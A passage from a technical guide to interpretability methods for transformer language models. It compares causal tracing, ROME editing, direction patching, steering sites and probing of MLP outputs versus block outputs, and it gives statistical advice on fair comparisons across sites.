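The matrix C describes how neuron activations vary over ordinary text, and using it keeps the effect on other inputs small. ROME in effect permanently patches the MLP output for one subject, using a vector found by optimisation instead of one taken from another run.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing barely predicted how well such an edit works at a given layer, although it should if it finds where a fact is stored. The paper tested 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Each fact was edited at nine layers, and the edit's success was compared with the tracing effect of the MLPs around that layer. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual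 choice for GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

These percentages partly reflect ROME's average success score, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods and measures of success. They also tried a version of editing designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing predicted success there, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

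The difference in how the two methods change the MLP output helps explain this result. Tracing restores a write that the model makes by itself. Editing creates a new write, which the stream carries to later layers whether or not the MLP had anything to do with the original fact. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there, and a large tracing effect at layer 17 doesn't make that layer the best place to edit.

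### Later layers that compensate

Removing a write can also have a misleadingly small effect because later layers compensate for it. Suppose an MLP adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. When its output is removed, a later layer that normally contributes nothing to that logit adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5 instead of 2.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally push down the most likely token and can compensate by pushing it down less. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and found that this self-repair was common but incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from a change in the final normalisation's divisor, which happens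 without any later layer reacting.

Later layers may also compensate only weakly in parts of some models. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers of Llama 3.1 70B in 2025, what later layers added to the residual stream barely changed. Strong compensation would have changed it more. However, they skipped whole layers rather than single MLPs.

To measure compensation, one can remove the MLP output twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding their writes at the recorded values. The difference between the two results is the effect of the later layers' response. Patching the whole block output with a vector from a real run is less likely to trigger such responses, because the token ends up in a state the model can produce.

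### A direction that works when the whole MLP doesn't

Researchers also patch single directions within an activation, in the hope of changing one feature and nothing else. Makelov and colleagues found that this can change a model's behaviour even when patching the entire MLP does not. A variant of their toy example shows how. The stream carries a number x, and the MLP has two neurons. The first copies x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but would add twice its value to the stream:

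```
n = (x, 0)        m = 0·n_1 + 2·n_2 = 0        output = x + m = x
```

Let the recipient have x = 1 and the donor x = 5. Patching both neurons changes n from (1, 0) to (5, 0). The MLP still writes 0, and the output stays at 1.

Now patch only the direction (1, 1)/√2. This replaces the recipient's component along that direction with the donor's and leaves the component at right angles unchanged:

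```
n = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)        m = 4        output = 1 + 4 = 5
```

The output now matches the donor's exactly, as if the MLP carried x to the output. The patch has used variation in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second neuron, which does affect the output but never varies without the patch. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron's direction dormant.

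Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the repeated name's position to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes almost nothing to the task. At each site, they used gradient descent to find the direction that best switched the position information, then patched along it at the prompt's last token.

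| Patch at layer 8 | Reduction in the correct name's logit lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the neuron activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part W_out discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A 100% reduction means the two names score equally on average. Patching all the neurons slightly helped the model give the correct name, while patching one direction removed nearly half of its lead over the other name. Removing the part of the direction that W_out discards eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect by itself.

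In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They object mainly to the test in the table's third row, which compares a direction with the same direction after removing the part that W_out discards. Makelov and colleagues' original toy network has three hidden units, with activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), doesn't affect the output. Patching only the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

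Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction changed at most 4.2% of answers in a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit lead is the better measure because circuits often have several components, and three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

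The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't affect the contrast between −8% and 46.7%. The layer 8 MLP doesn't pass the position on for ordinary inputs, but a patch along one direction can make it do so. That isn't how the model normally solves the task, whether one calls the effect an illusion or a discovery about what the network could do. Patching the whole MLP output as well as the direction is an easy way to notice the difference between what the patch can cause and what the model normally does.

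The example depends on the dimensions of neuron activity that W_out discards. The same effect could occur at the MLP output or the block output if some directions had no effect on later layers, but Makelov and colleagues argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to it. They also show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of W_out, the kind that ROME makes. Edits may therefore succeed through dormant directions in MLPs that never stored the fact, which would help explain Hase and colleagues' results.

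### Steering before the MLP, after it and after the block

If steering adds a vector v that is the same for every input, the choice of site has these effects on the block output:

```
add v to the MLP's input only:    h_l = h'_l + MLP(LN(h'_l) + v)
add v to the mid-block stream:    h_l = h'_l + v + MLP(LN(h'_l + v))
add v to the MLP output:          h_l = h'_l + m_l + v
add v to the block output:        h_l = h'_l + m_l + v
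```

The last two lines are the same, so adding a fixed vector has the same effect at either site. (In models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, v must be added after that normalisation.) The sites differ only if the added vector depends on the activation it is added to.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, study steering of this second kind. They train a small network, called an adapter, for each layer:

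```
h_l  →  h_l + W_2 φ(W_1 h_l)
```

Here W_1 reduces the vector to a few dimensions, W_2 expands it again, and φ is either a nonlinearity or the identity. They aim to match the results of fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They argue in two steps that the block output is the best site.

Fine-tuning can make a small change to the MLP's W_out, which adds (ΔW_out) n_l to the MLP's output. Steering the output can also add this term, but steering the MLP's input produces no corresponding term. This is a good reason to prefer steering after the MLP over steering before it.

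An adapter on the MLP output takes only what that MLP wrote as input, while one on the block output takes the sum of the MLP output and the rest of the stream. One paper argues for steering the block output because the MLP output is only 40% to 70% as long in a Llama 3.2 model, and infers that steering the MLP output misses changes to attention and to the rest of the stream. But the relative length of the MLP output doesn't limit what one can add to it.

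The sum isn't always more useful. Take a one-dimensional stream and two inputs:

| Input | Mid-block stream | MLP output | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An adapter on the MLP output can treat A and B differently, but one on the block output can't. If both MLP outputs were 1, only the adapter on the block output could treat them differently. In a related result, Adila and colleagues prove that how closely a linear adapter on the block output can imitate one on the MLP output depends on how similarly the two sites arrange the inputs. They also note that steering the block output can't treat the MLP's contribution separately from the rest of the stream, so they combine steering with weight changes. The block output is therefore a sensible default, but it isn't always the more expressive site.

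Averaged over six benchmarks, the adapters that Adila and colleagues trained came within 0.2 percentage points of full fine-tuning in Llama 3.2 1B and within 0.7 in Gemma 3 1B, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. ReFT, an earlier steering method, fell short of full fine-tuning by 6.5 and 10.9 points with the same number of parameters and adapters at every layer. ReFT also steers the residual stream, so the gap between the two methods must come from the form of the adapter or its training, not from the site. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering every layer.

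### Exchanging MLPs between two versions of a model

Patching usually moves activations between two runs of one model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, also moved activations and weights between a base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. He asked each version whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Fine-tuning made the answers worse on summaries of textbook chapters, and he wanted to know which parts of the network were responsible.

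He replaced the early layers of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model, then repeated this with only the attention sublayers or only the MLPs. The scores are d′ values, which are 0 at chance and negative if the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

| Taken from the base model | Apertus 1.5 8B, first 8 layers | OLMo 2 7B, first 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned model) | −0.04 | −0.50 |
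| Attention | 0.17 | −0.35 |
| MLPs | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Whole layers | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Everything (base model) | 0.43 | −0.12 |

In Apertus, attention and the MLPs each recovered about a third as much as the whole layers did. In OLMo 2, the MLPs recovered most of what the whole layers did, although the 95% intervals for the MLPs (−0.29 to 0.11) and attention (−0.55 to −0.19) overlap. Laubrock concludes only that both kinds of sublayer contribute.

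A patched MLP output is fixed in advance, whereas a transplanted MLP in this experiment computes a new output from whatever stream it receives, including writes from fine-tuned attention sublayers that were not present during its training. The combined models can therefore behave unlike either original. When the first 8 layers of Apertus came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ fell to −0.50, well below its value in either original.

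Laubrock also patched block outputs between the two versions of each model. Patching every token is equivalent to joining the donor's lower layers to the recipient's upper layers, which have different weights from the donor's, so it may not reproduce the donor's answer. Patching selected tokens was more informative. At layer 16 of 32, replacing fine-tuned Apertus's vectors for the text itself with the base model's left d′ near zero (−0.11), but replacing those for the tokens after the text, which contain the question, raised d′ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

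Fine-tuning may still have changed the text's own vectors, because by layer 16 the later tokens have already received information from the text in the layers below. Laubrock found that patching the text at earlier layers carried part of the difference in Apertus, up to layer 12, but not in OLMo 2.

### Three dates for the same answer

Probes, patching and the logit lens can give very different results when used on the residual stream to find the layer at which a model has an answer. In one example, researchers used multiplication prompts such as "7x24=168" and recorded a language model's stream at the tokens from which it predicts the answer's digits. They then inserted vectors from problems with a different answer, trying both vectors from a single problem and averages over many problems.

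| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20 |
| Patching | inserted answer very unlikely at layer 20, more likely over layers 22 to 24, full effect by layer 24 |
| Logit lens | had barely begun to move by layer 24 |

The model has probably not computed the product by layer 5. Attention may already have brought in information about the two factors, and a probe can partly predict the answer from that. The logit lens shows the answer late because it works only once the answer is in the form that the output matrix uses.

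Patching comes closest to showing when the model can use the answer, but it tests only whether the vectors at the patched tokens are enough to determine it. They are by layer 24 but not at layer 20, either because they don't yet contain the answer or because later layers still bring in information from the original factors. The product could also have been computed earlier at another token and copied over between layers 20 and 24. Telling these possibilities apart would require patching the attention and MLP outputs of those layers separately, and also patching the stream at the tokens of the factors.

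## Comparing the two sites fairly

Even on the residual stream alone, three methods gave three different layers for the same multiplication answer. Comparing two sites adds more possible sources of error. The MLP output and the block output may give different curves because they hold different information, or because the tokens, the scaling, the probe or the choice of layer favoured one of them. To tell which, a researcher has to keep everything except the site the same, preferably by settling those details before seeing any curves.

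### State the question

The right vectors to compare depend on the question being asked. An MLP output is a single change to the residual stream, so it is best compared with other changes. Because the block output is a running total, its closest MLP counterpart is the sum of the MLP outputs up to and including that block.

| Question | Measure | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Is the property easier to decode after layer l than before? | block output | block input |
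| Does layer l's MLP make it easier to decode? | block output | mid-block stream |
| Does the MLP's write contain it? | MLP output | mid-block stream and attention output |
| How much of what the layers have added comes from MLPs? | accumulated MLP writes | block output minus the embedding |

Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time on the block input, 78% on the mid-block stream and 79% on the block output. Someone who records only block outputs sees a rise of nine points and may credit the MLP, but eight of those points appeared before the MLP ran.

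### Record the same tokens at every site

The comparison needs five vectors per layer from the same run: block input, attention output, mid-block stream, MLP output and block output. Only four are new at each layer, because the block input is the previous layer's block output. With 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates and two bytes per number, storing these four takes about 1 MB per token, or 10 GB for 10,000 tokens. The recordings should pass the reconstruction check before anyone fits a probe.

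The overlap between layers also provides a check. Bianco and Shiller list the streams entering and leaving a layer as separate sites, but the stream leaving layer 10 is the same vector as the one entering layer 11, so the two should score the same. Their best score for pain is 0.652 at both sites.

Every site should use the same training, validation and test split, with related prompts kept together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a question but differ in the answer's time horizon. It keeps each pair in the same set, since a probe could otherwise exploit the shared question.

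### Fix the scaling

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ||w||². If one site's activations are 10 times larger than the other's, a probe there needs weights only a tenth as large for the same predictions, so the same λ penalises it 100 times less. Coordinates within a site also differ in scale, and the penalty makes the probe rely more on the large ones.

| Scaling | What it discards | When it makes sense |
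|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | nothing, but large coordinates are cheaper for the probe to use | when size is part of the question |
| Standardised (each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1) | the relative sizes of coordinates | as a default for probes |
| Unit length (each token's vector divided by its own length) | the length of each token's vector | for the stream, when asking what the next sublayer receives |

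Standardisation loses no information, because a linear probe without a penalty could undo it. It only changes which solutions a penalty favours. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data alone, separately for each site and layer.

Scaling each vector to unit length loses information and suits the MLP output badly. If an MLP outputs (0, 1) for one class and (0, 3) for the other, both become (0, 1). Dividing a stream vector by its length roughly matches the normalisation before the next sublayer, but no part of a standard model receives the MLP output on its own. It is better to divide every vector in the layer by the length of the block output, so that the vectors still add up. For example, a mid-block stream of (3, 1) plus an MLP output of (0, 3) gives (3, 4), which has length 5. After division, (0.6, 0.2) plus (0, 0.6) gives (0.6, 0.8).

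Standardising vectors can change the trend across layers as well as the overall scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) compared the similarity of words' vectors with human judgements of word similarity. With plain cosine similarity, later layers seemed to represent words less well. Standardising the vectors improved agreement and removed the decline.

### Handle massive activations at both sites

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four massive values in a typical input to Llama 2 7B. These occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. The values appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *House of Cards* (2024) traces such values to the wide vector inside an early MLP.

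Standardisation can make the problem worse. If one token in 100 has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 254. A difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens then shrinks to 0.004, and a penalised probe can hardly use it. This affects the block output in most layers, but an MLP output only if that MLP writes such values. It is therefore best to exclude the affected tokens before computing the means and standard deviations.

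Dropping the first token is enough for Llama 2 13B, but not for Mixtral 8x7B, where the massive values also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". In Mistral 7B, *House of Cards* found them at the first full stop instead of the first token, unless the input began with the special start token. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for values above 100 that are also around 1,000 times the median.

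A fair comparison also has to account for large coordinates at ordinary tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a few coordinates 10 to 100 or more times the median in every transformer it examines. These coordinates dominate a vector's length, so after the vector is scaled to unit length, they largely determine the size of its other coordinates.

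Any correction should apply to every site, including those whose curves look normal. Gahtan and colleagues applied their corrections to all their models, but they treat them as sensitivity checks rather than replacements for the main measurement, because a correction can introduce its own distortion. For instance, using a single token position substantially changed the Qwen3.5 results.

### Fit equal probes and tune each one

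Linear probes on the MLP output and the block output have the same number of weights. They should also be trained on the same examples, with the penalty chosen from the same range but separately for each site and layer.

The penalty matters because there are often few examples and thousands of coordinates, so a probe can separate the training classes perfectly. Logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by increasing the weights without limit, as *RAPTOR* (2026) explains. A penalty gives a finite solution, and the paper chooses the penalty's strength on validation data for each model, layer and concept. The range of strengths tried should be wide, and if the best one is at either end, the range was too narrow. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain scans, tries nine strengths spanning eight orders of magnitude for classification.

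Refitting the whole curve at several fixed regularization strengths is a useful extra check. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for a model that makes predictions from tables. Probe accuracy jumped by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 at all five strengths, which covered a 10,000-fold range. A jump that appeared at only one strength would more likely reflect the probe than the model.

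### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by memorising. They probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the words. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

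| Linear probe on | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers above ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Probes are slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, where they barely beat probes on an untrained network, but selectivity is clearly highest on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on remembering each word's usual tag. The same problem can arise when comparing sites, because the block output includes the word's embedding and the MLP output may not.

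Selectivity also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that activations can contain the information the control task needs even though its labels are random. A word's identity is in the activation, so a probe that uses it to predict the labels is still extracting information from the activation.

The objection matters for *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as tense. Accuracy for the base form was high in early layers, but selectivity was near zero, which Li and Subramani attribute mostly to surface correlations. However, the word itself nearly determines its base form. Any activation that identifies the word will therefore support both the real and the random labels, so we should expect low selectivity. For inflection, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

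Li and Subramani also found higher accuracy on the residual stream than on attention outputs, and suggest that the stream, including what MLPs add to it, better preserves information about words. The embedding in the stream could explain this result even if the MLPs added no information about words. Probing MLP outputs as well, and testing on words absent from the training data, would help distinguish between these explanations.

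The random labels should still let the probe use any shortcut it might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. Each control probe uses the same penalty as its real probe, so it measures what the real probe could memorise at that setting.

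For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times, divides the real probe's error by the average error of the probes fit to shuffled targets, and subtracts that ratio from 1. The score is 0 if the two errors are equal and 1 if the real probe makes no errors.

### Random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on the same architecture with random weights. This tests whether training the language model made any difference, whereas random labels test the probe. A probe may score surprisingly well on the random-weight network, because the network still receives real text and its residual stream still carries the embeddings.

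The warning also applies to sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained them on the residual streams of Pythia models. On standard measures, including how accurately text explanations predicted feature activations, randomly initialised models scored closer to trained models than to a control designed to score at chance.

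*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder baselines, such as resetting only one block. A version of this works well for an MLP output. A researcher can pass the recorded mid-block stream through an MLP of the same shape with random weights and probe the result, without rerunning the rest of the model. If a probe does no better on the trained MLP's output, there is no reason to think the trained MLP did more than pass the property along.

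### Choose the layer on separate data

Picking the best of many layers inflates the result. If all 32 layers have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

This bias can favour the MLP output. Neighbouring block outputs are so similar that their errors are largely the same. If the 32 stream scores behave like four independent ones, the best score will be only about 2 points too high. The best MLP layer would then beat the best stream layer by about 2 points, even if the two sites were equally good.

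In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) showed how large the problem can be with little data. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no real difference between the two classes. On each dataset, they tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and recorded the error at the best setting. That error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one classifier and in 38% for the other, although both did no better than chance on new data.

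Varma and Simon's remedy is nested cross-validation. An inner round chooses the settings using only the training data, and an outer round measures the error on data that had no role in the choice. They found that this almost removed the bias. In a comparison of sites, the inner round would choose the layer and the penalty separately for each site.

Choosing the layer on test data inflates scores by an amount that varies between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a smaller bias of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

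Smooth curves help keep the bias small. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested, so choosing a different one would have changed little. MLP outputs often give less smooth curves, so the bias may be larger there even when it is small at the block output.

The position of a peak is uncertain as well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its layer selection on 50 splits of the data. It selected layer 30 on 16 splits, layer 29 on 13 and layer 33 on 8. With this much variation, an MLP curve that peaks at layer 29 and a stream curve that peaks at layer 31 wouldn't show that the MLP came first.

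Sites and token positions add to the number of choices. Bianco and Shiller searched 16 layers and five positions, which gave 80 candidates for each site. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* makes the same point about trying many classification methods, and strongly advises against reporting only the best result.

### Put the interval on the difference

Two sites tested on the same prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Suppose the probes give these results on 1,000 test prompts:

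| | MLP probe right | MLP probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stream probe right | 750 | 50 |
| Stream probe wrong | 20 | 180 |

The stream probe is right 80% of the time (95% interval 77.5% to 82.5%), and the MLP probe 77% of the time (74.4% to 79.6%). The difference is 3 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.6. This interval excludes zero even though the two accuracy intervals overlap, because only the 70 prompts on which the probes disagree affect the difference.

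The opposite mistake is to call two sites different because one beats chance significantly and the other doesn't. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, point out that two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, so researchers need to test the difference itself.

They also warn against counting repeated measurements as independent. In their example, counting two measurements from each of ten people as 20 observations lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44. Tokens from the same prompt aren't independent either. A simple solution is to resample whole prompts with replacement, recompute the difference between sites each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. Repeating the analysis with different training splits shows how much the difference depends on the probes.

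### Add an intervention

One can test whether the model uses the property by patching the MLP output and the block output at the chosen layer, with the same donor prompts, tokens and measure of success for both. To remove a vector instead, it is usually safer to replace it with its average than to set it to zero. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B stopped working when they set its massive values to zero, but that its performance barely changed when they replaced those values with their averages.

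Steering comparisons need the same care. Bianco and Shiller steered Gemma 2 9B's choice between 2 and 3 and found the largest effects at layer 14's attention output. The strongest steering there shifted the logit gap by +2.00 in one direction and −2.19 in the other, compared with +0.94 and −1.56 at layer 15's block output. They conclude that the attention output is a particularly effective place to steer.

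That comparison uses different layers and different steering directions, each derived from its own site's activations. At layer 14's block output, the shifts were +1.19 and −1.03. With the same direction, steering a layer's attention output would differ from steering its block output only because the layer's MLP could respond to the steered attention output. The rest of the gap must therefore come from the direction. Using one direction at both sites would show how much of the advantage comes from the site.

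### An eight-layer example

The numbers in this example are invented. An eight-layer model processes sentences, and linear probes predict a yes-or-no property at the last token. The layers have no massive activations. The probe scores come from held-out prompts, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Layer | Attention output | Mid-block stream | MLP output | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
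| 2 | 54% | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 55% | 60% | **81%** | 74% |
| 4 | 80% | 86% | 70% | **86%** |
| 5 | 62% | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| 6 | 60% | 86% | 60% | 85% |
| 7 | 58% | 85% | 58% | 86% |
| 8 | 57% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

The stream's score rises to 74% at layer 3 and then to 86% at layer 4. The mid-block stream shows that the second rise comes with layer 4's attention. Layer 4's MLP writes something related to the property, but the stream's score is no higher afterwards. Someone with only the last two columns might say that layer 3's MLP computes the property and the stream carries it from then on, which would explain the first rise but not the second.

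There are at least four possible explanations for the pattern:

- **One early write:** layer 3's MLP makes the property decodable, and the later scores depend on its write.
- **Scale:** the property was already in the stream, but larger directions hid it from the probe until layer 4.
- **Attention copying:** layer 4's attention brings the property from an earlier token.
- **Later erasure:** layer 4 removes what layer 3's MLP wrote and stores the property in another direction.

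Write d for the difference between the two classes' average MLP outputs at layer 3. The class gap along d is how far apart the two classes' average streams are in that direction. Each pair of explanations predicts different results for at least one measurement:

| Explanations | Measurement | Result under the first | Result under the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early write or scale | Probe layer 3's mid-block stream with other scalings and more training data | stays near 60% | rises to about 80% |
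| Early write or copying | Probe h'_3 + a_4, which is layer 4's mid-block stream without layer 3's MLP output | about 60% | near 86% |
| Early write or erasure | Class gap along d in later block outputs | stays the same | shrinks |
| Scale or copying | Probe layer 3's block output with other scalings and more training data | rises to about 86% | stays near 74% |
| Scale or erasure | Class gap along d, in raw activations | stays the same | shrinks |
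| Copying or erasure | Run the model with layer 4's attention unable to read earlier tokens | falls to about 74% after layer 4 | stays near 86% |

More than one explanation can be true. Suppose that new scalings and more data barely change layer 3's scores, and that the class gap along d stays the same through layer 8. Scale and erasure are then unlikely explanations. Suppose also that the probe on h'_3 + a_4 reaches 84%, and that preventing layer 4's attention from reading earlier tokens lowers the block output's score to 75%. Then layer 3's MLP writes the property and the write survives, but attention also brings in a second copy, and the probe does almost as well with that copy alone.

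Patching can show which copy the model uses. If patching layer 3's MLP output at the last token moves the logit gap between the two answers by 0.2, and patching layer 4's attention output there moves it by 2.6, the model relies mainly on the copy that attention brings from earlier tokens. Researchers could then patch layer 3's MLP output at those earlier tokens. If that moves the gap by 2.4, the MLP is important, but at earlier tokens than the one they probed.

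### What common patterns support

| Observed pattern | What it supports | What it doesn't show | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MLP output scores well above the mid-block stream | the MLP makes the property easier to decode | that later layers use it | probe the block output, then patch the MLP output |
| The MLP output and the mid-block stream score equally | the MLP's write contains the property | that the MLP computed it | compare with an MLP that has random weights |
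| The stream's score stays level while later MLP scores fall | the property remains decodable from the stream | that one early write supplies it | measure the class gap along the early write's direction |
| The score rises between the block input and the mid-block stream | attention makes the property easier to decode at this token | which token it came from | stop attention from reading particular tokens |
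| The block output scores below the mid-block stream | the MLP makes the property harder for this probe to decode | that the information is gone | try more data and a nonlinear probe |
| The sites differ only under one scaling | the scaling affects the comparison | that one site holds more information | look for massive activations and large coordinates |
| Trained and random-weight models give similar curves | the inputs and architecture are enough to produce the curve | that training had no effect on the property | test on words absent from the probe's training data |
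| The best MLP layer beats the best stream layer | little, if the same data chose the layers | that MLP outputs are the better site | choose layers on separate data and put an interval on the difference |
| A probe scores highly but a patch has little effect | the property is decodable at that site | that the model ignores it | patch several layers or tokens together, and check for compensation |
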